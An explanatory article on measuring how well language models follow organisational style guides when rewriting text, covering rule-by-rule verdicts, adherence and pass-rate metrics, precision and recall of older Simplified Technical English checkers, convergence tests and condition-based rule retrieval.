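# Checking whether a language model follows a written style guide when it rewrites text

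## What a rule-by-rule check records

A style guide sets out how people in an organisation, such as a newspaper, government department or manufacturer, should word and lay out their texts. Some rules are mechanical, such as a limit on sentence length or a ban on semicolons, while others, such as a call for a respectful tone, leave more to the writer. Organisations have begun using language models, programs that produce text in response to written instructions, to apply their guides. An editor gives the model the guide and a draft, the *source text*, and the model returns a new version, the *rewrite*. To check the rewrite against the guide, the editor can record whether it followed each rule. This takes longer than giving the rewrite an overall mark, but it shows what went wrong.

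Organisations often have practical reasons to standardise their language. *Are Style Guides Controlled Languages?* (Suchowolec, 2014) describes the printing-press maker Koenig & Bauer, which writes a separate manual of up to 800 pages for each custom-built press. The firm wanted to assemble its manuals from stored passages, which fit together only when different writers use the same terms and sentence patterns.

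Applying a style guide by hand is slow, which is why organisations are interested in using models. According to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025), the BBC hoped that a model could put stories from local news organisations into house style, so that it could publish more of them without longer production times. A senior journalist would still review each story. Lewis, in *Dylun*, gives a similar motive for experiments at the Welsh Government, where a small team of content designers edits a large volume of public information. The experiments used small models that have since been replaced, including Llama 3.1 and Phi3. The designers found the rewrites easier to read than the drafts, but they wanted the models to follow specific parts of the style guide more closely. Giving the models the whole guide did not solve this, because some of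 them edited the guide instead of the draft.

### The parts of a rule

A style guide may require writers to spell out an abbreviation at first use. The *condition* of this rule is that the text contains an abbreviation, and the *action* is to give the full name first. The rule also has a *scope*, the part of the text where it applies (for example, running prose but not code samples), and it may have *exceptions*, such as abbreviations that every reader knows.

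The *conditional* page in the manual for Vale, a program that checks prose against rules written as code, contains all four parts. The condition is any run of three to five capital letters. The action is to introduce those letters first, in brackets after a string of capitalised words, as in "World Health Organization (WHO)". The sample text defines WHO, then uses both WHO and DAFB, which it never defines. Vale reports DAFB in ordinary prose but ignores it in code.

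Writing the rule out like this means deciding details that the English sentence left open. "EU" has two letters, so the pattern does not match it. If the rule is supposed to cover it, that is a *missed violation*, a real fault that the check does not report. If a writer puts NEVER in capitals for emphasis, the check raises a *false alarm*, a report of a fault that is not there. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a test of whether coding agents obey the written policies of software projects, splits its rules in the same way and gives the reason to review conditions separately from actions: a condition that is too narrow hides violations.

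Human readers also need style rules to be precise. In its manual for writers, Koenig & Bauer originally asked them to name the cause of a hazard in one word or a short, expressive sentence, and gave one example with a verb and one without. Writers and editors could read such rules in more than one way, and Suchowolec reports that the resulting inconsistency made passages harder to reuse. The firm replaced the rule with a stricter one that ruled out full sentences and required an exclamation mark at the end. For the cause of an error, it required a full sentence with a verb and a full stop.

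### Program checks and judge models

Code alone can check some rules. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents a test built from 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can verify, including word limits, forbidden words and a ban on commas. The paper contrasts these with instructions such as "write with a funny tone", which have no clear standard.

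Some rules need grammatical analysis, which makes them harder to check than a rule about commas but easier than a rule about jokes. The ban on the passive voice is the usual example. A search for a form of *to be* followed by a word ending in *-ed* catches "the form was changed", but it also catches "the clerk was tired", where "tired" is an adjective, and it misses "the form was sent". A program that labels each word's part of speech does better, and Vale accepts rules that refer to such labels. Even so, "the shop was closed" can describe a state or an act, and only the context shows which.

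A *program check* is a verdict that ordinary code computes. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. GitLab, a software company, runs Vale on its own documentation and grades the results as errors, warnings or suggestions, so that a breach of trademark guidelines counts for more than a matter of taste. Program checks can be too literal. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and does so in bold. The asterisks that mark the bold make an exact comparison fail. They therefore added a looser score, which accepts a response if any of eight versions of it passes, such as one without its asterisks or without its first line. GPT-4, which they tested in November 2023, followed 83.6% of the instructions on the strict score and 85.4% on the loose one. But the loose score can also pass a response that exceeds a word limit,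 because the program may cut a line before counting.

For rules that call for judgement, researchers use people or a *judge model*, a language model that receives the rule and the text and returns a verdict. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used one to grade criteria such as "positive language" and "precise language" from 0 to 10. Such a grade needs a cut-off to become a verdict. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, sorts its rules into those checked by code, those checked by a judge model with written criteria, and those that only a person could decide, though it does not score the last group. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 707 long instructions for AI agents, combined methods. For a rule such as "the abstract should be no less than 100 words", a model found the abstract and a program counted the words. Judge models make mistakes,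 so their verdicts also need checking.

Every kind of check gives one of three verdicts on a rule: *followed*, *broken* or *not applicable*. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, required its judge model to choose from equivalents of these three for every rule and give a reason, which lets a person audit the verdict later. Researchers disagree on how to count a rule that does not apply. *ANCHOR* (2026) instructed its judge model to mark it as passed, whereas Qi and colleagues left it out.

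### Five rules on two sentences

Suppose a council wants to reword this notice:

> The CPO must receive applications for a residents' parking permit by 1 March, and late applications will be refused. The new online form, introduced after complaints about the old one, can be completed in ten minutes.

A model returns this:

> The CPO must receive your application for a residents' parking permit by 1 March. You can complete the new online form in only ten minutes.

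The council's guide has five rules. These are the verdicts on the rewrite, marked by hand.

| Rule | Condition | Means of checking | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No sentence has more than 20 words | None | Code | Followed | The sentences have 14 and 11 words |
| 2. Spell out an abbreviation at first use | The text has an abbreviation | Code | Broken | "CPO" has no full name |
| 3. Write percentages with the % sign | The text has a percentage | Code | Not applicable | There is no percentage |
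| 4. Use the active voice | None | Grammatical analysis | Followed | "Must receive" and "can complete" are active |
| 5. Keep a neutral tone | None | Judgement | Disputed | Readers may differ over "only" |

One careful reader will mark rule 5 as broken because "only" promotes the form and the source text didn't. Another will mark it as followed because "only" is an ordinary word and ten minutes isn't long. Both have understood the notice, but the rule allows either judgment. The council could settle the disagreement with a narrower rule, as Koenig & Bauer did: add no word that praises the service, such as "only", "easy" or "simply". Code could then search for the listed words, but it would miss unlisted praise such as "a breeze".

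### Three ways to add up the verdicts

Suppose a model has rewritten $N$ texts under the same guide. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if rule $j$ applies to rewrite $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $f_{ij}$ be 1 if the rule applies and the rewrite follows it, and 0 otherwise. Three summaries are in common use:

$$A_j=\frac{\sum_{i} f_{ij}}{\sum_{i} a_{ij}} \qquad S_i=\frac{\sum_{j} f_{ij}}{\sum_{j} a_{ij}} \qquad P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f_{ij}=a_{ij}\ \text{for every } j\right]$$

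The *adherence rate* $A_j$ is the share of rewrites that follow rule $j$, among those to which it applies. $S_i$ is the share of applicable rules that rewrite $i$ follows. The *all-rules pass rate* $P$ is the share of rewrites that break no rule; the bracketed expression is 1 for such a rewrite and 0 for any other. If no rule applies, the fractions are undefined and the checker should report no value for them. The parking notice has four applicable rules, so its share is 3/4 or 2/4, depending on who judges rule 5. It fails the all-rules test either way because of "CPO".

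These summaries can put two models in opposite orders. In the invented verdicts below, every rule applies to every text.

| Rewrite | Sentence length | Abbreviations | Active voice | Neutral tone | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, text 1 | followed | broken | followed | followed | 75% |
| Model A, text 2 | followed | broken | followed | followed | 75% |
| Model A, text 3 | followed | broken | followed | followed | 75% |
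| Model A, text 4 | followed | broken | followed | followed | 75% |
| **Model A, adherence rate** | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | |
| Model B, text 1 | followed | followed | followed | followed | 100% |
| Model B, text 2 | followed | followed | followed | followed | 100% |
| Model B, text 3 | broken | followed | broken | broken | 25% |
| Model B, text 4 | broken | broken | broken | followed | 25% |
| **Model B, adherence rate** | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% | |

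Model A follows more of the rules on average than model B (75% against 62.5%), but B has the higher all-rules pass rate (50% against zero). The rankings differ because A's faults are spread evenly across its texts, while B's are all in two texts.

Real models can also change rank between the two measures. Qi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 met 57.9% of individual requirements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.6%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet met every requirement in 24.9% of the instructions and DeepSeek-R1 in only 22.2%. Those gaps are small, and the ranking doesn't always change. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found the same ranking of models on both measures. The number of faults is a fair measure of the remaining work if an editor corrects every rewrite, but the all-rules pass rate matters more if the rewrites go straight to readers.

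### What a single grade hides

Model A never spells out an abbreviation. An editor would see this immediately from the adherence rates, but not from either of the model's two averages. Adding one line to the prompt might fix it. Model B has no single weakness like this, so its owner would do better to look for what texts 3 and 4 have in common.

Earlier studies of rewriting mostly gave each rewrite one grade for following instructions. In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained models at Google to rewrite passages on request and had five language experts rate 80 examples. For "instruction success", the experts gave 0 if the rewrite largely ignored the instruction, 1 if it followed it in part, and 2 if it followed it fully *or mostly*, with minor deviations. Human rewrites averaged 1.83, the best RewriteLM model 1.65, and ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) 1.48.

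The scale suited the instructions it was used on, which averaged about six words, like "make the text more formal", and had little to itemise. A style guide may contain dozens of requirements, and a rewrite that breaks a minor one can receive the top grade of 2, the same as a rewrite that obeys them all. Model A could therefore earn a perfect average while breaking the abbreviation rule in every text.

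### Why meaning needs its own check

The model's rewrite of the parking notice omits the warning that the council will refuse late applications. None of the five rules covers this omission. Deleting text even makes the rules easier to follow, since a deleted sentence can't be too long or in the passive. Lewis describes the same danger with readability formulas. Because they reward short words and short sentences, a model could improve its score by cutting the complicated parts of medical guidance, and lose what the author wanted readers to know.

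Rule 2 creates the opposite risk. The source text doesn't define "CPO", so a model that wrote "Central Permit Office (CPO)" would satisfy the rule but might have made up the name.

Shu and colleagues therefore had their experts give separate ratings for whether a rewrite followed the instructions, whether it kept the content, and whether it avoided inventing facts. But their content scale is as lenient as their instruction scale. Its top grade allows a rewrite to lose one or two elements of meaning, so the parking notice could receive full marks without its warning.

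A simple measure of similarity between the source text and the rewrite is also inadequate. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) point out in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that such a measure cannot distinguish a change of style from a change of fact, so a rewrite scores lower for making the changes the user asked for. In one of their examples, the writer has to make the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. A version in which the Chinese president "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady" stays close to the original wording but gets the guest wrong. On a set of 500 rewrites that included deliberate errors of this kind, many similarity measures showed no correlation with human judgements of whether the content had been preserved.

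Governments that use models for this work also check accuracy and style separately. The Scottish Government's *Using large language models (LLMs)* lists accuracy and conformity to the style guide as separate checks. The Welsh Government's *Dylun*, the official record of its rewriting tool, describes a process in which the original author checks the facts and a content designer checks the style. The tool was still in development in July 2025.

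## Grading the checkers of Simplified English, from the 1990s to now

Some of the most careful early tests of style checkers come from aircraft maintenance. In 1979 European airlines asked manufacturers to consider a single restricted form of English for their manuals. At the time, Boeing wrote in American English, Hawker Siddeley in British English, and firms such as Fokker in English as a foreign language, according to STEMG's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Many of the manuals' readers knew little English, and misreading an instruction could cause an accident.

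The aerospace industry published its first guide to Simplified English in 1986. The guide is now an international standard, ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English (STE). STEMG, a working group of the European aerospace and defence industry, maintains it. According to STEMG's *About ASD-STE100*, the current version, Issue 9 of January 2025, has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words. Each approved word generally has one meaning and one part of speech. For example, "fall" means to move down by gravity, never to decrease. The dictionary also lists about 1,200 unapproved words with alternatives, and writers may add technical terms from their own field.

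These examples from Issue 9 appear in Nieminen (2025), in *Expert in the Loop*, a master's thesis on technical writing at the aircraft maker Saab:

| Rule | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Use a dictionary word only as its listed part of speech | Set the lights to the dim position. | Dim the lights. |
| Use no more than three words in a multi-word noun | Install the terminal tags on the forward overheat thermocouple of the turbine. | Install the forward turbine overheat thermocouple terminal tags. |
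| Do not use auxiliary verbs to make complex verbs | Adjust the temperature. | The temperature must be adjusted. |

Another rule allows only one instruction per sentence, unless the mechanic has to do two things at the same time.

### Boeing's checker

Boeing built a program to check manuals against the standard, and *Using Bracketed Parses to Evaluate a Grammar Checking Application* (Wojcik, Harrison and Bremer, 1993) reported how well it worked. Earlier programs had only looked words up in a list. They could not tell the noun "test", which the standard allowed, from the verb, which it banned, so they flagged both. Boeing's program first worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence, sometimes choosing among hundreds of possible structures. The developers set it to read "The door was closed" as a state and "The damage was repaired" as an act, so that it would report only the second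 as passive.

The researchers sampled 297 sentences from about 20,000 that had gone through the checker over three months in 1991. To test its reports, they marked the correct structure of each sentence by hand and ran the checker again, forcing it to use that structure. They took the 267 violations from this second run as the true ones. In the ordinary run, the checker had reported 302 violations, of which 64 were false alarms, and had missed 29 true ones.

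Two fractions summarise such a result:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{violations correctly reported}}{\text{all violations reported}}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{\text{violations correctly reported}}{\text{all violations in the text}}$$

False alarms lower precision, and missed violations lower recall. Boeing's checker had a precision of 238/302, or 79%, and a recall of 238/267, or 89%. The recall is probably too high. The program found no structure for 25 of the sentences, so any violations in them were missing from both runs. Violations it had no way to detect could not count as missed either.

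### SECC and the trouble with comparing checkers

*Technological evaluation of a controlled language application* (Adriaens and Macken, 1995) tested SECC, a program that checked telecommunications manuals at Alcatel Bell in Belgium. SECC also rewrote the sentences it found fault with, and in that respect it is closer to a language model. Its rules came from Alcatel's own guide to simplified English, not from the aircraft standard.

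Alcatel's guide illustrated its rules with sentences from the company's manuals. Adriaens and Macken used 238 examples of violations and 15 of correct usage. Unlike the Boeing team, they marked every violation by hand before running the program.

| | Boeing's checker (1993) | SECC (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 297 | 253 |
| True violations | 267 | 541 |
| Violations reported | 302 | 574 |
| False alarms | 64 | 73 |
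| Missed violations | 29 | 40 |
| Precision | 79% | 87% |
| Recall | 89% | 93% |

Adriaens and Macken warned against concluding from the table that SECC is the better checker, even though its results are better on both measures. Boeing tested its checker on a random sample of real text, much of it by writers who were already supposed to be following the standard. SECC was tested on sentences from a list of bad examples, which Alcatel's writers had produced before the guide existed. The Boeing study covered only the most frequent kinds of violation, while the SECC study covered every rule the program could check. The two teams also established the true violations differently, and the programs dealt with different subjects and rules.

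A checker's precision depends heavily on which sentences it is tested on. SECC's test had about 2.1 violations per sentence and Boeing's about 0.9, so SECC had many more chances to flag a real violation. Boeing's checker had lower precision even though it raised fewer false alarms per sentence (0.22 against SECC's 0.29).

The same effect can mislead anyone who uses an old checker to grade a new model. Suppose a checker finds 90% of violations and raises 30 false alarms per 100 sentences. On a poor draft with 200 violations in 100 sentences, it reports 180 real violations and 30 false ones, a precision of 86%. On a good rewrite of the same length with only 20 violations, it reports 18 real ones and 30 false ones. Its precision falls to 38% because there are fewer real violations to find, even though the checker works as well as before. Anyone grading the rewrites therefore has to measure the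 checker's precision on a sample of them.

Adriaens and Macken then fixed the easy faults, mostly in SECC's dictionaries, and reran the program on the same 253 sentences. Precision rose to 93% and recall to 94%, which they thought was close to the best SECC could do. But they had used these sentences to find the faults, so the new figures show that the repairs worked but can't be used to predict how SECC would do on new text. Wojcik and colleagues planned to avoid this problem by improving their checker with their 297 sentences and then collecting a new set to test it.

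False alarms bothered the writers who used these programs more than missed violations did, since a writer seldom learns of a missed violation. Boeing's writers complained about false alarms more than about anything else, and Adriaens and Macken feared that too many would lead users to reject a tool altogether. Someone measuring how well a model follows a guide has more reason to worry about missed violations, because each one makes the model appear to follow the guide better than it does.

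### Results for single rules

The Boeing team also published its counts for each kind of violation. Precision and recall for the six most common kinds follow from those counts:

| Kind of violation | Reported | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong part of speech | 120 | 22 | 7 | 82% | 93% |
| Unapproved word | 71 | 6 | 5 | 92% | 93% |
| Missing article | 38 | 13 | 1 | 66% | 96% |
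| Noun cluster | 30 | 7 | 5 | 77% | 82% |
| Passive | 17 | 7 | 8 | 59% | 56% |
| Two commands in one sentence | 14 | 3 | 3 | 79% | 79% |

The checker's overall figures were good, including a recall of 89%, because word choice made up almost two thirds of all reports and the checker handled it well. On the passive, it missed nearly half of the violations, and four in ten of its reports were wrong. These percentages are rough because the sample contained only 18 true passives, but an editor who cared mainly about the passive could not have relied on the overall recall.

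SECC was weak at checking for missing articles. Alcatel's guide required "the" before a noun for something specific and "a" or "an" before a singular noun for something non-specific. Only 32% of SECC's reports under this rule were correct, and it found 75% of the real violations. SECC flagged any singular countable noun without an article or similar word, so it needed a dictionary that correctly marked every noun as countable or not. When the dictionary wrongly listed a noun as countable, SECC raised a false alarm. It reported nothing for the many nouns that can be either.

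An evaluator can use figures like these to correct a count of violations. If a checker with SECC's record reports 100 missing articles, about 32 are real. Those 32 are 75% of the articles actually missing, so the text has about 43 missing articles, less than half the number reported. This correction works only if the checker's precision and recall are about the same on the new text as on the test sentences.

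Even with a better dictionary, a checker could not always have determined which articles were missing. The aircraft standard of the time called for an article "if possible". Heald and Zajac (1996), in *Syntactic and Semantic Problems in the Use of a Controlled Language*, give the example of an engineer who wrote that indicators connect to the buses "via transformer and dimming circuit". This could mean "a transformer and dimming circuit", which is one device, or "a transformer and a dimming circuit", which is two. Both versions are good English, and only someone who knows the aircraft can say which is true. A model that adds articles to satisfy the rule could therefore change the wiring that the manual describes.

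The difficulty remains. STEMG's *Tools for STE* advises companies choosing a checker to ask how much "noise" a program produces. Its example of noise is a "missing article" message where an article would be wrong.

### Certain and possible errors

SECC's developers knew that some of their rules needed information the program didn't have. For example, the guide's rule was to avoid splitting an infinitive unless the emphasis was on the adverb. SECC could find a split infinitive but couldn't determine what the writer wanted to emphasise, so it reported a *possible error* and left the sentence alone. It reported a *certain error* where the developers believed the pattern was always wrong, as with "a" before a vowel sound, and it corrected many of these itself.

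Alcatel's guide had 141 rules, and SECC could check 72 of them. For 55 it reported certain errors and could correct them, for ten it reported certain errors without correcting them, and for seven it gave only a warning. It did not check the other 69, so its recall of 93% applies to only about half of the guide.

Adriaens and Macken later checked the warnings in a larger set of sentences and found that only 40% pointed to a real error. SECC reported missing articles as certain errors, but an even smaller share of those reports, 32%, had been right. The developers had labelled these errors "certain" because of what they believed about the rule, and the test showed they were wrong. Anyone who asks a judge model how sure it is of a verdict should likewise compare its answers with hand-marked examples.

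If a checker reports a certain error, the score can count the rule as *broken*, as long as the checker's precision on that rule is high. A person should judge possible errors, because counting them all as violations would lower the model's score for good sentences, and ignoring them all would miss real violations.

### Feeding the corrections back in

Because SECC rewrote sentences, Adriaens and Macken could give the program its own corrected sentences to see whether it would change them again. They called this a *convergence test*, and as far as they knew, nobody had done one before.

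They took every sixth sentence from a collection of Alcatel texts, which gave 503 sentences. In the first run, SECC found nothing wrong with 164 sentences, corrected 238, and reported errors or warnings in the other 101 without correcting them. They then ran the 238 corrected sentences through SECC again. A sentence passed if the second run reported no new certain errors and repeated the earlier messages about uncorrected faults, except where a correction had dealt with the cause. New warnings about possible errors did not count against a sentence.

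SECC made further corrections to 31 of its own sentences. Another 24 failed because a new certain error appeared without a correction, or because an earlier message had vanished for no good reason. The convergence rate was therefore

$$\frac{238-55}{238}=77\%.$$

Some failures came from conflicts between rules that each made sense on their own. SECC changed "A total of 25 ISDN exchanges were operational" to "25 ISDN exchanges were active" by removing "a total of" as wordy and replacing the unapproved word "operational". In the second run, it flagged the new sentence because a number at the start of a sentence must be in words. SECC's dictionary also replaced "therefore" with "thus", even though one of its grammar rules was to avoid "thus".

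Poor or incomplete grammatical analysis accounted for about half of the 55 failures. SECC treated the heading "Phase 1:" as an instruction and changed it to "Phase one:". In the second run, it identified the heading correctly and changed it back. In another case, it removed the capital letters from "Exchange Auxiliary Control", the name of a component, then parsed "exchange" as a verb and produced "Interchange auxiliary control."

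The researchers fixed 17 of the failures, which raised the rate to 84%. Not every failure was harmful. For one sentence, the first correction helped SECC identify more of the sentence's structure, and the second run reported two real problems that the first had missed.

The test takes little work because nobody has to mark violations by hand. For the same reason, it cannot show that a correction is right. A sentence could be wrong and still pass if SECC misapplied a rule in the same way twice.

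### Running the test on a language model

An editor can run a convergence test on a language model with the same guide and a set of ordinary drafts:

1. Give the model the guide and a source text. Tell it to change only what breaks a rule and to return the text unchanged if nothing does. Save the rewrite.
2. Start a new conversation, so that the model has no record of the first run, and give it the rewrite with exactly the same instructions.
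3. Compare the two versions and list every change.
4. Have a program or a person decide whether each change repaired a violation, caused one, or only replaced one acceptable wording with another.
5. Put the changed texts through a third time to see whether the model reverses itself, as SECC did with "Phase 1".

Step 4 matters more for a language model than it did for SECC, because a model may reword a sentence that has nothing wrong with it. Nieminen often saw this in the untrained version of the model tested at Saab, which replaced words that STE already approved. A convergence rate alone would not distinguish such a change from a new violation.

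Suppose a model changes 80 of 100 drafts in the first run and leaves 60 of those 80 rewrites unchanged in the second. Its convergence rate is 75%. If 12 of the 20 rewrites it changes again only swap one permitted wording for another, the model had trouble with the rules in the other eight, or 10% of its rewrites. The 12 harmless cases still matter to an editor who wants stable wording, but they need a different remedy, such as a stricter instruction not to change correct sentences.

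Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so the editor should repeat the second run several times on each rewrite and report how often the rewrite stays the same. The editor should also mix in some texts with known violations, to catch a model that gets a perfect convergence rate by returning everything unchanged in the second run.

A high rate would not show that the rewrites are faithful to their sources. In the council's parking notice, the model dropped the warning about late applications. Its only input in the second run would be its own rewrite, so it could not detect the omission.

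### Language models and the standard

The first large test of language models on STE, *SPECIALEX* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024), covered only the dictionary. It left out the writing rules on the advice of experts, including representatives of STEMG. *SPECIALEX* tested whether 15 models could use words from Issue 7 (2017) in their approved part of speech and meaning. The best model overall was GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. It scored between 0.92 and 0.97 when it wrote new text around a given word, but only 0.75, 0.62 and 0.48 on the three tasks that involved rewriting a faulty text.

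Part of that gap may come from the scoring. For part of speech, the model had to replace a word with the dictionary's listed alternative, and a program then checked how the rewrite used that alternative. A good rewrite that solved the problem another way could be marked wrong. GPT-4 judged meaning, so those scores also include its mistakes. The results are now mainly of historical interest, though they suggest that testing models on writing new text can overstate how well they will edit existing text.

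Nieminen tested the kind of help that Saab's writers wanted, including rewriting engineers' notes into STE. Nieminen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on examples from the writers and on pairs of source documents and published manuals. Six technical writers ranked three versions of each answer without knowing their sources. The versions came from the original model, the fine-tuned model, and an expert or a published manual. The writers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original in 45 of 66 evaluations, or 68%. On questions specifically about STE, they preferred it in 13 of 18.

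These figures show that the training helped, but they don't measure how often the model followed the rules, because a writer can prefer one text to another when both break several rules. Even when the writers ranked the trained model's answers to the STE questions first, those answers averaged only 3.3 out of 5. The test was also small, and three of the six writers had helped to create the training examples.

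In their comments, the writers criticised the original model for using "perform" instead of "do" and "initiate" instead of "start", and for putting several steps in one sentence. They praised the trained model's short instructions and approved words. However, they preferred the original model for one translation from Swedish, because the trained model left out a security step from the start of the source text.

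The writers also found faults in the published manuals, such as two work steps in a single sentence and inconsistent phrases like "Do a leak check" and "Do a check for leaks". A test that treated the published text as the correct answer would reward a model for copying these faults. It is safer to check each rule directly, as the SECC researchers did when they marked violations by hand.

STEMG's June 2026 white paper, *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends developing benchmarks for how well AI writes and translates in STE. It acknowledges that AI checks text against the standard with "varying levels of accuracy" but gives no figures. People are already using the standard to control models. *Simple English* (2026), a set of instructions for AI agents listed on skills.sh, takes its rules from STE and shows 13,500 installations. Sébastien, in *ASD-STE100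 Simplified Technical English*, writes that language models are good at following constraints like a strict rulebook, but offers no measurements.

A benchmark would have to label each test sentence with its type of text and include a list of the company's approved terms, because the rules a sentence breaks can depend on both. STE lets a company use an unapproved word if it is part of an official technical term, so whether the word breaks a rule can depend on the company. STEMG permits the passive sentence "During the transmission, the data was corrupted" in a description, because nobody knows what corrupted the data, but it does not allow passive sentences in a procedure.

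## Deciding which rules apply to a text

A checker must determine whether a rule applies to a text before checking whether the text follows it, as the rule on passive sentences in Simplified Technical English shows. This first step determines which rules a model should follow when it rewrites the text and which rules a person should count when scoring the rewrite.

### A matcher that sees only the condition

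An organisation can put its whole guide in the prompt, but much of it will be irrelevant to the text. The usual alternative is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches the guide for the passages closest in meaning to the text and gives the model only those. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, argue that this is the wrong way to look for rules. Their example is a Wikipedia sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization". A search of Wikipedia's neutrality policy for similar passages finds advice on describing political movements. But the sentence breaks the rule against stating disputed descriptions as fact in Wikipedia's own voice, and that rule shares few words with the sentence.

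Their system, TAG (Task-Aligned Retrieval), checks whether the text meets each rule's condition. To create the rules, a language model first picks out the passages in the guide that tell a writer to do or avoid something, splits those that contain several instructions, and restates each instruction as a condition and an action. Someone must be able to check the condition by looking at the text, so "The text is biased" is too vague. A better condition is "The sentence makes an evaluative claim in the author's voice without attributing it to anyone." The matching action is to use a neutral term, or to attribute the claim to a source if the text names one. The model also merges duplicate rules and flags conflicting ones. An ordinary program then discards any rule whose source passage it cannot find in the guide.

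Next, a matcher, which is also a language model, receives the text and a single rule and answers yes or no to whether the rule applies. It judges each rule separately, so a guide with 119 rules needs 119 answers per text. The matcher sees the rule's name, condition and subject tags, but not its action. Sun, Xu and Li withhold the action because a model that sees it tends to pick rules that look useful, even when their conditions do not hold. Suppose a rule says to use plain words in texts for the public. A matcher that saw "use plain words" might apply the rule to an internal memo, since plain words would improve almost any memo. Without the action, it can judge only whether the memo is for the public.

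The matcher must also return "no" in doubtful cases and when applying the rule would mean inventing facts. This is a sensible default for a rewriting tool, because applying a rule wrongly can spoil a correct sentence, while missing a fault leaves the text as it was. The default is riskier in scoring, because every doubtful case would drop out of the score, and models may do worst on those cases.

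Finally, the rewriter receives the text and the actions of the matched rules, without their conditions. It may carry out an action only if the edit needs no outside information. If it can't carry out any action, it writes "NONE" instead of the list of applied rules and copies the text unchanged. Without this option, a model might change a correct text just because the prompt asked for a rewrite.

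A matcher can also score how strongly a rule applies. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) describes customer-service agents with guidelines of the form "When X, then Y". A model scores how strongly each guideline applies from 1 to 10, and the agent uses those that score 6 or more. The system also distinguishes actions the agent should take once, such as offering a discount on a pizza, from those that last for the whole order, such as never recommending pineapple. Style guides contain both kinds. A ban on semicolons covers the whole text, but a writer spells out an abbreviation only once, so a model that edits a long document in sections has to check whether an earlier section has already defined "WHO".

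### Testing the matcher on three sets of rules

Sun, Xu and Li tested TAG on 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had reported for breaking the neutrality policy between 2020 and 2024. Each sentence came with an editor's description of the fault. A 2024 study of Wikipedia instead compared model rewrites with the editors' own edits. In the TAG test, DeepSeek-V4 was the matcher, and both it and the smaller Qwen3-30B wrote rewrites. A judge model checked whether each rewrite fully removed the fault and scored from 1 to 5 how well it preserved the facts.

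| What the rewriter received | Faults fixed, DeepSeek-V4 | Faults fixed, Qwen3-30B | Facts preserved, DeepSeek-V4 | Facts preserved, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 32.7% | 6.5% | 4.70 | 4.94 |
| Similar passages (best result) | 60.8% | 58.9% | 4.44 | 3.79 |
| All rules | 63.5% | 62.6% | 4.24 | 3.99 |
| Rules chosen by the matcher | 68.2% | 64.5% | 4.13 | 3.70 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of "up to 12.2%" over similar passages. This is a relative gain, from 60.8% to 68.2%, or 7.4 percentage points. The matcher's lead over giving the model every rule is smaller, at five of 107 sentences for DeepSeek-V4 and two for Qwen3-30B. Two students also rated rewrites of 40 of the sentences without knowing which method had produced them. They judged 92.4% fixed with the matcher, 85% with all the rules and 65% with similar passages. The matcher's lead over similar passages was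 statistically significant, but its lead over all the rules was not.

The matcher shortened the prompt considerably, passing an average of 21 rules to DeepSeek-V4 and 33 to Qwen3-30B, but choosing them took one model call per rule. Rewrites made with the matcher also preserved the facts slightly less well than those from any other method.

Further tests help explain the gain. With Qwen3-30B, splitting the policy into separate rules but still choosing them by similarity raised the share of faults fixed only from 53.3% to 54.2%. Choosing among the same rules by their conditions raised it to 64.5%. Precise conditions also helped. Without the step that makes conditions checkable, the matcher selected more rules (28.4 on average instead of 22.1), and DeepSeek-V4 fixed fewer faults (63.6% instead of 68.2%).

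The evidence for hiding the action is weaker. When the researchers showed a matcher the action and had it judge whether the rule was *relevant*, the share of faults fixed again fell to 63.6%. But this matcher differed from the original in both respects, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from revealing the action.

Matching helped less with the other two sets of rules. For PEP 8, the style guide for the programming language Python, DeepSeek-V4's code scored 9.36 out of 10 on an automatic style check with the matcher and 9.32 with all the rules. It already scored 9.21 with similar passages, perhaps because code often resembles the rule that governs it. The third set was the contract rules of the NBA, the North American basketball league. On problems with a single transaction, DeepSeek-V4 got 65.6% right with the matcher and at most 55.7% with similar passages. On problems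 with two transactions, it got only 36.2% right with the matcher, less than the 43.5% it got with no rules. The matcher chooses the rules, but the model must still combine several of them to solve these problems.

The Wikipedia test could not measure whether TAG leaves correct text alone. Every sentence in the test contained a fault, and any rewrite more than 98% identical to the original automatically counted as a failure, so "NONE" was never the right answer. To check this, someone adopting the method for a style guide would need to add texts that already follow the guide and count how many TAG leaves unchanged.

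### Missing a rule and misapplying it

A model can break a rule because it doesn't notice that the rule's condition holds, or because it notices and carries out the action badly. *Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls these *triggering errors* and *execution errors*. In the paper's test, RuleBench, models received a question and three "if ... then" rules, only one of which applied, and had to choose a rule before answering. Choosing the wrong rule was a triggering error, and choosing the right rule but drawing the wrong conclusion was an execution error.

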